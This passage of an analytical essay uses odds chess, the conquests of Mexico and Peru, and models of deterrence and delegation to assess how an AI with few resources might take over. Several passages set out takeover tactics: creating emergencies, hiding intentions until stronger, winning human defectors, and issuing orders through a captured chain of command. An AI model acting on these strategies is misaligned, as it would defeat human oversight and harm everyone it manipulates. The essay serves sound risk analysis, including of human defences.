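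Leela Chess Zero, a program whose neural network learned chess by playing against itself, has versions designed to start with fewer pieces than their opponents. Volunteers first added a setting called contempt, which makes the program choose moves as if its opponent were weaker. This wasn't enough to beat the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024, when Leela played without one of its knights. Navara won 7–3 by preparing well and following simple principles, according to Sadler's *GM David Navara* (2024).

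The volunteers then trained new networks for odds games. In Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, project members explain that a Leela network plays 100,000 to 500,000 games a piece down against a network that imitates humans. The two never swap sides, so the Leela network learns how to play from behind and which mistakes a human opponent is likely to make. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports that an early version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Komodo had scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three earlier matches against grandmasters at the same odds.

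The next improvement changed how the program looks ahead. Leela examines a tree of possible moves and replies, and returns more often to the ones that look good. The share of its attention that a reply receives works as a forecast of how likely the opponent is to choose it. With more computation, the attention shifts towards the best reply, so the program in effect expects a nearly perfect opponent. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, prevents this by freezing the forecast after the program has looked at the opponent's replies $N$ times. From then on, the probability of reply $a$ is

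$$P(a) = \frac{N_a}{N}$$

where $N_a$ is how many of those $N$ looks went to reply $a$.

Suppose $N$ is 10, and the program has examined the right reply to a trap six times and a natural-looking mistake four times. It will keep treating the mistake as 40% likely. If the trap gives it a 60% chance of winning after the mistake and 2% after the right reply, its overall chance is $0.4 \times 0.60 + 0.6 \times 0.02 \approx 25\%$, much better than a solid move with a 10% chance. An ordinary search would eventually spend nearly all its time examining the right reply, value the trap at about 2%, and reject it.

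Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, increasing the number of positions from 800 to 20,000 made the program play worse. It searched further ahead, but it also assumed that its opponent did the same. When the forecast of the opponent's moves was frozen, extra computation kept helping. More computing power may therefore do little for a party that is far behind unless it can also realistically predict its opponent's mistakes.

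The resulting style is the opposite of the amateur's. Leela avoids trades, even if that means retreating a knight to a worse square, and steers towards pawn structures that humans have seldom played. Avoiding trades makes sense against any opponent because, as Kaufman (2025) points out in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, it is better to be behind in material by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

### Results against masters and grandmasters

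The most careful test of rook odds took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela over the internet. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and wins and draws earned prize money. Playing at the club ruled out secret help from a computer. Leela ran on Kaufman's home computers. The rook-odds version played at blitz speed (a few seconds a move) and handled up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card.

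In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, which is 22 points or 71%. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating of a player who would be expected to score that much against them with equal pieces:

$$2166 + 400 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{0.71}{0.29}\right) \approx 2321$$

This is called a performance rating, and 2321 is about the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. Many of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and probably better than their official ratings. Leela's performance rating was higher, at 2417, in the 17 games against players with some kind of master title. Leela often allows a draw by repetition when an opening goes badly. Weaker players tend to accept, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

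Winning with an extra rook required nearly perfect play. Every human winner had an accuracy of at least 97% in Stockfish's analysis, while some players lost with 90–92%. The winners simplified into endgames that Leela couldn't hold. The losers rarely made obvious blunders, but Leela kept the position so complicated that they eventually missed something, and then they usually lost through a series of further small mistakes.

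Seven games had other handicaps. Leela won both games it played without one knight, including one against the highest-rated player present, an International Master. In the five games it played without either knight, it won one, drew three and lost one, though one of the draws came from a computer crash.

Grandmasters have done badly against Leela in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The table compares these results with the Jerusalem match.

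| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for each human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem players, average 2166 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 out of 31 (71%) |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 out of 59 (75%) |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 (68%) |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14 out of 16 (88%) |
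| Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 out of 34 (41%) |

Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 of the 59 games against the top 50. That gives it a performance rating of 2909, higher than any human's peak rating in ordinary chess. Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, won a single game at knight odds, which was still better than his rivals had managed. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) gives the other top-50 players' score as 4% from 80 games, with no wins.

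Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the public challenge in March 2026 that produced Xiong's result. Leela played without its queen and the human without one knight, and the first titled player to beat it over 30 consecutive games would win $300. At three minutes a game, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. The organisers then allowed an extra second a move. Several more grandmasters failed before Xiong won 20–14, despite a losing record on his first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

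Skill can make up for more missing material than the Stockfish experiment suggested. An amateur rated 1100 won that experiment easily with an extra queen, but against the Leela version built for queen odds, a player needs to be close to International Master strength just to break even in blitz. These results are still consistent with titotal's broader claim that some gaps are too large for any skill to overcome. A program with only its king can't win, and giving up even a knight seems to be too much against the best humans when they have time to think. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, Blass judged in October 2025 that Leela would still lose to them at knight odds with 90 minutes a game.

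### Why less time favours the program

Leela usually took one to two seconds a move in the 2026 challenge. A human with three minutes for 70 moves has about 2.6 seconds for each. An extra second a move raises this to 3.6, and the Jerusalem time limits would raise it to 107. The human starts with a winning position, so Leela depends on the human making mistakes, and every extra second helps the human avoid them.

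Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in Jerusalem, a difference of nearly 600 points. The usual estimate is that humans play about 500 points better with long time limits, so extra time may matter even more when one side is playing for traps. The comparison is rough, however, because the two groups of opponents were very different. *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026) estimates that a strong grandmaster with three minutes and an extra second a move plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with half an hour and ten extra seconds a move.

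Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would be evenly matched at knight odds if he had ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Over 70 moves, that is about three times as long as he had when he scored 12.5%. Going from 12.5% to 50% is an improvement of about 340 rating points, so if Kaufman is right, each doubling of Nakamura's time would add more than 200 points.

People also learn between games. Xiong said playing many fast games against the queen-odds version had helped him. Blass expects that if top players scored 50% at some handicap, they would do better in a rematch. But the programs have also improved between matches, and between 2024 and 2026 they improved faster than the people did.

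### Material, mistakes and time

Whether the weaker side can win depends on how much material it lacks, how well it can predict its opponent's mistakes, and how long the opponent has to avoid them. Ratings give a rough idea of how much each matters.

- **Material.** Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values each extra point of handicap at about 70 rating points. After the Jerusalem match, the project estimated that an even match at long time limits needs a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds, so the choice between the two moves the result by 200.
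- **Predicting mistakes.** In Joshi's test, the best result with a frozen forecast was about 370 rating points better than the best result with ordinary search. Against humans online, the gain was about 150.
- **Time.** The difference between blitz and long games was about 600.

Time mattered most in these tests, and overseers may be able to control it. When people refuse to act on urgent requests, or require a pause before any irreversible decision, they are choosing the longer time limit. An AI that wanted to exploit human mistakes would have a reason to create emergencies.

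Predicting mistakes may be harder outside chess. Leela's developers had huge numbers of recorded human games, exact rules for simulating new ones, and more than a million games against real opponents to learn from. An AI trying to control people would have an enormous written record of how they behave, but it couldn't replay a struggle for control 400,000 times. Leela could also lose five games at rook odds in Jerusalem and keep playing, while an AI seeking control might get only one attempt.

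The side with more material has an easier task if it only has to avoid losing. In the discussion below Kaufman's report on Nakamura, an amateur posted three games he had drawn against Leela at rook odds. He blocked the position with pawns and, in two of the games, moved his king back and forth between two squares dozens of times. Chess programs judge some blocked positions poorly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example that Stockfish evaluates as winning for White, though a human can see that White's extra pieces have no way through. But Stockfish, rated about 3700, still beats every human. The post concludes that an AI could likewise win a fight for control of the future without being better than people at everything.

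### What chess leaves out

Both chess players see the whole board, but in a real conflict an AI could hide its intentions, its copies or its money, and people could hide what they know about it. titotal lists secret information, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies among the real-world features that help the more intelligent side. Chess players can't invent new pieces, whereas a better weapon could make the old balance of forces irrelevant. However, developing one would usually take slow physical experiments.

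Chess pieces also can't change sides. An army consists of people, and an AI could persuade, bribe or deceive some of them into helping it, so a large part of humanity's material could become the AI's. A single player decides every move for the white pieces, whereas governments and companies would have to agree on what was happening before they could respond together.

The rules of chess also bar the human from an obvious defence, getting help from another computer. Kaufman limited the 2026 prize to titled players partly because weaker ones would almost certainly have needed secret computer help to win. With an extra queen and an ordinary chess program to suggest moves, almost anyone could beat Leela. People facing a dangerous AI could use other AIs, and titotal suggests that a less intelligent but more controllable one might defeat a much cleverer rogue. This works only if the helpers are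 reliable and don't side with the rogue.

Chess players take turns, so a fast player cannot move twice in a row. In a real conflict, an AI could act many times before people responded if it thought much faster than they did. Its physical actions would still take as long as anyone else's.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that a chess game begins with a fixed handicap and neither side can delay the start. titotal thinks that an AI caught early could face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity and computers. That is a far greater handicap than a missing queen. But as a commenter on the post objects, a clever AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weakest. It could behave well until its odds improved, as in Karnofsky's scenario. Humans would have their largest advantage at the start, when they had the least reason to suspect a conflict.

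## How small forces conquered large societies

In the best-known cases of small forces conquering large societies, many soldiers changed sides. From 1507 onwards, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 450 Spaniards, and the Aztec capital surrendered to him a little over two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men.

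Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that these cases make it more plausible that an AI with few resources could take over the world. He draws the lesson that a small force can occasionally conquer large regions quickly, despite:

1. having only a tiny share of the world's resources and power;
2. having technology and cunning that are better than its opponents', but not much better;
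3. knowing very little about the place when it starts;
4. being disunited.

The Spanish conquerors often fought each other. Cortés was disobeying the governor of Cuba, who sent an army to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war during the conquest of Peru.

Kokotajlo was arguing against a common assumption that an AI starting out in a laboratory would need godlike technology to take over, because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he proposed that conquest is mostly diplomacy. A conqueror gets people to obey by winning battles and by looking like the claimant everyone else will end up obeying. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to beat everyone at once.

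Kokotajlo gives two reasons for the conquerors' success. The first is technology, though he doubts it was enough by itself. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. The second is strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he thinks came from experience. The Spanish and Portuguese had spent decades invading unfamiliar societies, and the people they attacked had no practice at dealing with such invaders.

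The technological lead may have been larger than he allows. Neither American empire had iron weapons, horses or ocean-going ships, all of which Europeans had been improving for many centuries. Even with these advantages, the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times.

### Mexico

*Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (Hassig, 2016) gives numbers for most stages of Cortés's campaign. Tlaxcala was an independent confederacy on the route inland. Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, was a city of more than 200,000 people on an island in a lake.

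| Stage | Spaniards | Indigenous soldiers with them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with Tlaxcala, September 1519 | About 300 | 40 or 50 | Stalemate, then an alliance |
| Entry into Tenochtitlan, November 1519 | About 250 | A few thousand | Capture of the emperor, Moctezuma |
| Return to Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | About 1,300 | 2,000, plus those already there | Rout, with over 860 Spaniards lost |
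| Siege of Tenochtitlan, May to August 1521 | About 1,000, of whom about 600 were in the land armies | 60,000 to 75,000 at the start | Surrender of the city |

The expedition nearly ended in Tlaxcala. Spanish crossbows, guns and light cannon could break up the Tlaxcalans' formations, but 300 men were too few to exploit the gaps. According to an account of the campaign on HistoryNet, 50 Spaniards died, most of the others were wounded, and food was running out. The porters could have carried enough ammunition for only seven to twelve hours of hard fighting, and Cortés would have failed if the Tlaxcalans had kept fighting.

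The Tlaxcalans stopped fighting Cortés because he could help them against the Aztecs, who had been at war with them for decades and were winning. Armies in the region fought in lines, and the larger army usually won because a line was hard to break. The Tlaxcalans had just seen Spanish weapons break their own lines. If the Spaniards did the same to the Aztecs, thousands of Tlaxcalan soldiers could pour through the gaps. Internal politics also helped, since one of Tlaxcala's rulers stood to gain if a rival's war against the Spaniards failed. Hassig has no doubt that the Tlaxcalans initiated the alliance, though Cortés claimed it as his victory.

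Moctezuma had enough elite warriors to keep Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, but he let him in without a fight. Six days later Cortés took him prisoner and ruled through him for almost eight months, which gave a few hundred men control over an empire of millions. While Cortés was away defeating a force from Cuba, largely by bribery, the 80 Spaniards he had left behind massacred unarmed Aztecs at a festival. The city rose against them even though they still held the emperor. Cortés returned with reinforcements but was trapped, and he lost nearly two-thirds of his men as they fled at night.

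Cortés won the siege a year later, in 1521, with fewer Spaniards than he had commanded in that rout. The biggest difference was that he now had many more allies. He also had thirteen small warships, which protected the attackers on the causeways and kept food and water from reaching the city. By then, the defenders had been through an epidemic.

### Whether smallpox decided it

Smallpox reached the Valley of Mexico in October 1520 and, by Hassig's figures, killed about 40% of the population of central Mexico within a year. The dead included Cuitlahua, Moctezuma's successor as emperor. Historians disagree about the death toll. McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1994) describes a dispute in which the historian Francis Brooks called the epidemic mild. The journalist Mark Stevenson calls smallpox the Europeans' most effective weapon and cites a medical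 historian's estimate that it killed at least 150,000 of the capital's 300,000 people.

Several readers of Kokotajlo's essay, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests, rather than technology or strategy. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then dropped that limit after reading three long histories. He points out that Cortés allied with Tlaxcala and captured Moctezuma before the epidemic, which killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies.

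He also pointed to how outnumbered the Spaniards were. The Inca empire had at least 8 million people, or about 48,000 for each of Pizarro's men. Even if disease had killed 90% of them, which is more than he thinks it did at the time, 4,800 would have remained for each Spaniard. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its strength, because its chain of command collapses too.

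Before reading the histories, Kokotajlo had written down what he expected to find, and he scored his forecasts afterwards in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He concluded that Cortés would definitely have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%. (He had also expected steel armour to be the most important technology, but ended up putting horses first.)

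The order of events only partly supports him. Cortés entered the capital without the help of smallpox, but he was driven out before it arrived. By the time he won, the epidemic had killed an emperor who most urgently needed to regain the loyalty of the cities that paid him tribute. It had also killed many Tlaxcalans, but Tlaxcala wasn't trying to hold an empire together.

### Who conquered the Aztecs

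Spaniards made up less than 1% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. Most of the other soldiers had recently been Aztec subjects, according to Oxford University Press's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021). Hassig thinks that indigenous leaders were probably in command whenever large forces fought. When the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in late June 1521 and executed them on top of the main temple, tens of thousands of the besiegers went home. They returned in July, once the city was clearly weakening. This fits Kokotajlo's picture of people joining whoever looks likely to win, but it also means Cortés could have lost nearly all his power within a week.

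Many historians now reject the question of how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. Dyck (2024) calls it misleading in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books. In one of these books, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among the region's peoples, who used the Spaniards for their own purposes.

Kokotajlo can accept most of this, since he thinks the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy. But it changes what the case is evidence for. By his own figures, Cortés's side had 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous warriors at the end and the Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000, so the final battle may have been fairly even. The surprising part is that the Spaniards, rather than the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling everyone.

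This took much longer than two years. When the city surrendered, there were about a thousand Spaniards in Mexico, and two city-states, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, were better placed than they were to dominate the region. Campaigns in and around the former empire went on for another 26 years. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other and took power, and he attributes this mostly to factors other than cunning. One was probably that more Spaniards kept arriving from overseas while new epidemics killed people who might have resisted them.

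### Peru

About 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled an empire of 8 to 10 million people (Lakeman 2025, *Conquest of the Incas*), so most of the population had no strong reason to defend them.

The empire was also in turmoil before Pizarro arrived. An epidemic had killed the emperor Huayna Capac (in 1528, according to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*), and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. Historians usually identify the disease as smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards, but an article from the Inter-American Institute revives an older diagnosis of bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes. If that is right, Europeans didn't cause the civil war even indirectly, and Pizarro was simply lucky to arrive just after it.

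Atahualpa, the brother who had won, was at Cajamarca with about 80,000 troops camped nearby. Pizarro invited him to a meeting in the town square on 16 November 1532. Atahualpa came with an unarmed retinue, and the Spaniards ambushed it with guns and cavalry and seized him within minutes. They killed more than 7,000 people in a day, according to PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel*. The rest of the army backed away, perhaps because attacking would have endangered the emperor's life. Pizarro never fought the 80,000, although writers often describe the day as a victory against odds of hundreds to one.

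For the next eight months, Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa and collected a roomful of gold as ransom, then had him killed. Capturing one man paralysed the empire because he held so much of its authority, and the civil war had just eliminated the obvious alternative ruler.

In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo lists three mistakes the Incas made. They let the Spaniards past their forts, went unarmed to meet them, and kept obeying their emperor after the Spaniards captured him. He thinks the Incas would have avoided all three if they had known what happened to Moctezuma. They knew nothing about it, whereas Pizarro had talked to Cortés before setting out.

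With help from some of the Inca generals, the Spaniards took the capital, Cuzco, within about a year of the ambush. They then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, until he escaped and led a rebellion in 1536. By then the Incas understood their enemy much better, and Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. R. Alan Covey's history, which Dyck reviews, describes how the Incas also captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. But Manco couldn't retake Cuzco, and his support faded. The guerrilla war that followed the conquest lasted 36 years, according to the writer Kim MacQuarrie in an interview with James Blake Wiener.

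Archaeology suggests that Spaniards don't deserve most of the credit for the invasion, although Spanish chronicles, the only surviving written accounts, gave it to them. Pringle's *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?* (2010) describes a study, led by the anthropologist Melissa Murphy, of the remains of 258 people from around the time of the conquest. Science News' *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence* adds that one skull had apparent gunshot damage and a few others had wounds from steel weapons. But Inca weapons probably caused most of the fatal head injuries, which suggests that Andean allies did much of the killing. The team thinks the victims may have died in the 1536 uprising near Lima, but the deaths could date from any time between 1470 and 1540, so some may have happened before the Spaniards came.

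### The Portuguese ports

Albuquerque's conquests matter to Kokotajlo's argument because neither epidemics nor civil war explains them. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon. Portugal was small and fairly poor, and the empires around the Indian Ocean were far richer. Portugal planned to seize the ports that controlled the region's sea trade rather than conquer the empires themselves. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, with help from local allies and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro received.

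Barnett objected that Albuquerque captured trading posts rather than civilisations, so his success wasn't unusual enough to reveal much about AI. A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions similarly described the Portuguese in India as a very minor power that had taken some disputed territory at the edges. Kokotajlo answered that Malacca was a city-state with a larger population and army than Albuquerque had, and that winning while so badly outnumbered is surprising whatever is captured. This is a good reply about individual battles, but it doesn't show that the Portuguese conquered India.

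The Portuguese advantage was also specific to the sea. Their ships were excellent gun platforms, and the Indian Ocean's trade passed through a few narrow places that ships could control. Inland, where their ships couldn't go, the Portuguese were much weaker. Even at sea, Albuquerque's plan was incomplete in 1513. His attack that year on Aden, which would have closed the Red Sea, failed, and he didn't secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513.

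### Counting the failures

Anyone who searches history for small forces that won will find some, but Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases this way. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence. He also argues that he hasn't left out a third American empire that survived, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He says he started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that similar stories from the same period existed, and found Albuquerque by searching for one.

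His best point is the one about the two largest empires, although they aren't independent tests, because Pizarro copied Cortés. The prediction is weaker evidence, because someone who searches for a successful conqueror will probably find one even if most such attempts fail. A better test would have been to choose a period and region first, then list every expedition in it.

Many similar expeditions ended in disaster. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had once sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, roughly as many as Cortés had led towards Tenochtitlan. Narváez had similar weapons and had seen Mexico. But he found no rich empire, no ruler whose capture would bring him a kingdom, and no ally like Tlaxcala, which had fed and reinforced Cortés. Hunger, disease, shipwreck and attacks destroyed the expedition, and only four of the 300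 reached Mexico City, eight years later.

When asked at his talk about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. If these were the only failures, and Cortés and Pizarro the only successes, the success rate would be 14% to 25%. The real rate could be higher or lower, because this estimate leaves out smaller conquests and expeditions that local people defeated.

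Europeans also failed against some societies they found. The commenter who belittled the Portuguese in India pointed out that they achieved nothing of note in Japan or China. The Spanish were much less successful against the Maya, who were divided into many small states, so capturing one king didn't give the Spanish control of the rest. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

The same problem affects longer collections of examples. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 essay, gives historical precedents for thirteen ways a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. Its precedents for takeover include Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans, the Bolsheviks and the British East India Company. All of them succeeded, and the essay uses them to argue that fears about superintelligence follow a familiar pattern.

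But such a catalogue can't show how often attempts succeed. Ten successful takeovers could come from 12 attempts, which would make success normal, or from 1,000, which would make the success rate 1%. The catalogue would look the same either way because it leaves out the failures. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* makes the related point that stories convey concrete risks well but predict the future badly, partly because most are too specific to be probable. Forecasters prefer to start from a reference class, a set of similar cases that includes the failures. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects several reference classes for advanced AI, while acknowledging that the technology is in a real sense unprecedented.

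Even a low success rate could be dangerous if there were many attempts. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because both sides learn from them. The Incas didn't hear about the Aztecs' defeat in time, but people would probably hear about an AI that had tried to seize power and failed, unless it had hidden what it was doing.

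### How much was cleverness

The conquests can't show the effect of intelligence alone, because the two sides had different knowledge and weapons. What Kokotajlo calls cunning is mostly experience, which is a kind of knowledge. Nothing in these events suggests that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they fought.

Cortés made some clever decisions. He won over most of the army that came to arrest him, and he had warships built for a lake. Hassig shows that, until the end of 1520, Cortés fought only when most of his enemies' soldiers were busy farming, outside the Aztec war season. But he also made serious mistakes. He attacked a small Tlaxcalan party that was testing his intentions, and later led 1,300 men into a city that had already risen against him. The alliance that saved him depended on the Tlaxcalans working out how to use his weapons, so some of the cleverness behind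 the conquest was theirs.

The cases therefore support the leverage argument better than the dominance argument. Pizarro gained control by seizing a ruler on whom an empire depended, and Cortés by offering a much larger ally something it badly wanted. Neither needed to be more intelligent than his opponents, though an AI that was more intelligent might find such opportunities more often. An AI would presumably have no practice at taking over the world, but Kokotajlo suggests that intelligence could give it the benefits that experience gave the conquistadors.

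An AI would share some of the conquistadors' advantages. Humanity is at least as divided as Mexico was, and a government losing a war might accept an AI's help for the same reason Tlaxcala accepted Cortés's. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. An AI would also start out knowing far more about humans than Cortés knew about the Aztecs, since he had heard only rumours of a rich empire. But humans are in a better position than Atahualpa was, because they, like the AI, have read about Cortés.

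An AI would be worse off in other ways. The Spaniards carried their own weapons, could live on local food, and had Tlaxcala to retreat to after their worst defeat. An AI needs chips and electricity, which would at first belong to the people it was trying to control. It also couldn't count on an epidemic that spared its own side. Barnett suggested that an AI might create one, since it can't catch human diseases, but this would be self-defeating while it still needed people to run the power stations.

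Humanity also has no single ruler. Someone who captured the head of one government or company would still face all the others, much as the Spanish faced many separate Maya states. The danger is greater within a single organisation where everyone obeys orders from one office, because an AI that controlled that office's messages could give orders in its name without capturing anyone.

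## How a few people can govern many

A small force that conquers a large society still has to govern people who greatly outnumber it, as every ordinary government does. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), thought nothing in human affairs more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. He reasoned that the governed always have more force than their rulers, so rulers must depend on opinion, meaning what people believe about their government. Some believe that it benefits them, or that no replacement they could easily get would be better. Others believe that it has a right to rule, often only because it is old.

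Hume argued that a tyrant cannot rule by fear alone, because he is one man and "his bodily force can reach but a small way". His subjects fear the people who would carry out his orders, and those enforcers need a reason other than fear to obey him. Hume wrote that a Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards like men.

The leverage argument starts from the same puzzle. The many are stronger than the few only when they act together, which is hard to do. A small group can therefore govern a much larger one if it controls what joint action depends on, such as punishments, the chain of command, and ways of finding out what other people will do. This argument differs from the one about humans and chimpanzees because it relies on deterrence, delegation and coordination, and doesn't require the small group to be more intelligent than the people it governs.

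### Deterring a crowd with one punishment

A ruler who can punish only one person can sometimes deter a whole crowd. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, the crime-policy scholar Mark Kleiman (2009) explains how, using a model he developed with Beau Kilmer. Al decides whether to obey a rule, and then Bob does. Obeying costs $10, breaking the rule carries a $15 penalty, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both men break the rule, the authorities pick one of them at random, so each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying.

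Al can predict what Bob will do. If Al breaks the rule, Bob can obey and lose $10, or break it too and lose an expected $7.50, so Bob will break it. Al's expected loss is then also $7.50, so both break the rule. But suppose the authorities announce that they will punish Al if both break it. Breaking the rule is now certain to cost Al $15, so he obeys. Bob would then be the only offender if he broke it, which would be certain to cost him $15, so he obeys too.

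The same method works on a crowd of 100. If all 100 break the rule and the ruler punishes one at random, each expects to lose 15 cents, so the threat barely deters them. Suppose instead that the ruler publishes a numbered list of all 100 and promises to punish the offender nearest the top.

- Person 1 will lose $15 by breaking the rule, whatever the other 99 do, so he pays the $10.
- Person 2 works out that Person 1 will obey. She would then be the highest offender on the list, so she obeys.
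- Person 3 works out that both of them will obey, and reaches the same conclusion about herself. So does everyone else, down to Person 100.

Nobody breaks the rule, so the ruler never has to carry out the threat. But everyone's obedience depends on the people higher up the list. If Person 1 is willing to lose $15 on principle, he uses up the only punishment and the other 99 can break the rule without penalty. The other 99 could also reimburse Person 1 for about 15 cents each, since obeying costs the 100 people $1,000 in total and breaking the rule together costs them only $15.

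A ruler without a list can promise to punish whoever rebels first. This works while people have to rebel one after another, because nobody wants to start. If all 100 rebel at the same moment, nobody is first, so the ruler has to choose someone at random and the expected penalty is back to 15 cents. In a real revolt, the crowd might also remove the ruler before he punished anyone.

Kleiman's authorities always keep their promise, but a real ruler may prefer not to. Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, study a government that can crack down only once, while activists decide one at a time whether to join a protest. The crackdown punishes $B$ protesters at random, and each of them loses $C$. Let $g$ be what an activist gains from a protest that everyone eventually joins. The size at which the risk becomes too small to deter anyone is the whole number $m$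 for which

$$\frac{BC}{m} < g < \frac{BC}{m-1}$$

and if everyone is patient enough, at most $m-2$ activists ever join.

Suppose the government can punish only one person, who loses 10 if punished, and $g$ is 3. A third protester would face an expected loss of $10/3 \approx 3.3$, which is more than $g$, but a fourth would face only $10/4 = 2.5$. The government won't use its only crackdown on the first protester, because everyone else could then join safely. If it waited after a third had joined, a fourth would follow, and then everyone else. It would therefore crack down when the third joined, and the third person, knowing this, stays at home. The protest stops at two people, and if a protest that small is useless, nobody joins.

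A stronger government may face a larger protest because it can wait longer. If it could punish ten people instead of one, the limit in this example would rise from 2 to 32.

These results depend on people joining one at a time and seeing how many have already joined. If 1,000 people instead decide at the same moment, as in Jehiel and Leduc's simpler model, a revolt by everyone can sustain itself unless the government can punish more than a fraction $g/C$ of them, which is 300 people with the numbers above.

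Rulers therefore benefit from keeping people apart. Jann and Schottmüller (2015), in *How Jeremy Bentham would defend against coordinated attacks*, model a prison where a breakout succeeds if the prisoners who revolt outnumber the guards. If the prisoners can agree on a plan, the warden needs as many guards as prisoners. If they are isolated from each other but can see the guards, the warden usually needs far fewer, though the number still grows with the size of the prison. If they also can't see the guards, one guard is almost always enough in a large prison. This last arrangement is the panopticon, which the philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1787.

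To see why one guard is enough, suppose the warden kept 50. A prisoner would revolt only if about 50 others seemed likely to. But when many prisoners decide independently, the warden can predict the number of rebels fairly accurately. If he expected more than 50, he would hire more guards, and if he expected far fewer, he would dismiss some to save money. The only stable outcome is for the warden to switch unpredictably between one guard and none, while each prisoner almost never revolts. The warden's control still depends on the guard obeying him.

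### Delegation and the chain of command

The ruler of 300 million people can't supervise them all in person, but could supervise ten people, who could each supervise ten more. The number of layers, $L$, needed to reach everyone is given by

$$10^L = 300{,}000{,}000, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \log_{10} 300{,}000{,}000 \approx 8.48$$

The ruler gives orders to only ten people, which is what makes delegation so powerful. The drawback is that some of each order gets lost on the way down. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson built a model of this loss in companies, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out and extend. It measures the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. If that fraction is 90% at every layer, the fraction that survives to the bottom is

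$$0.9^{8.48} \approx 0.41$$

Small changes in compliance make a large difference:

| Compliance at each layer | Share of the ruler's intentions carried out at the bottom |
|---|---|
| 99% | 92% |
| 95% | 65% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 80% | 15% |

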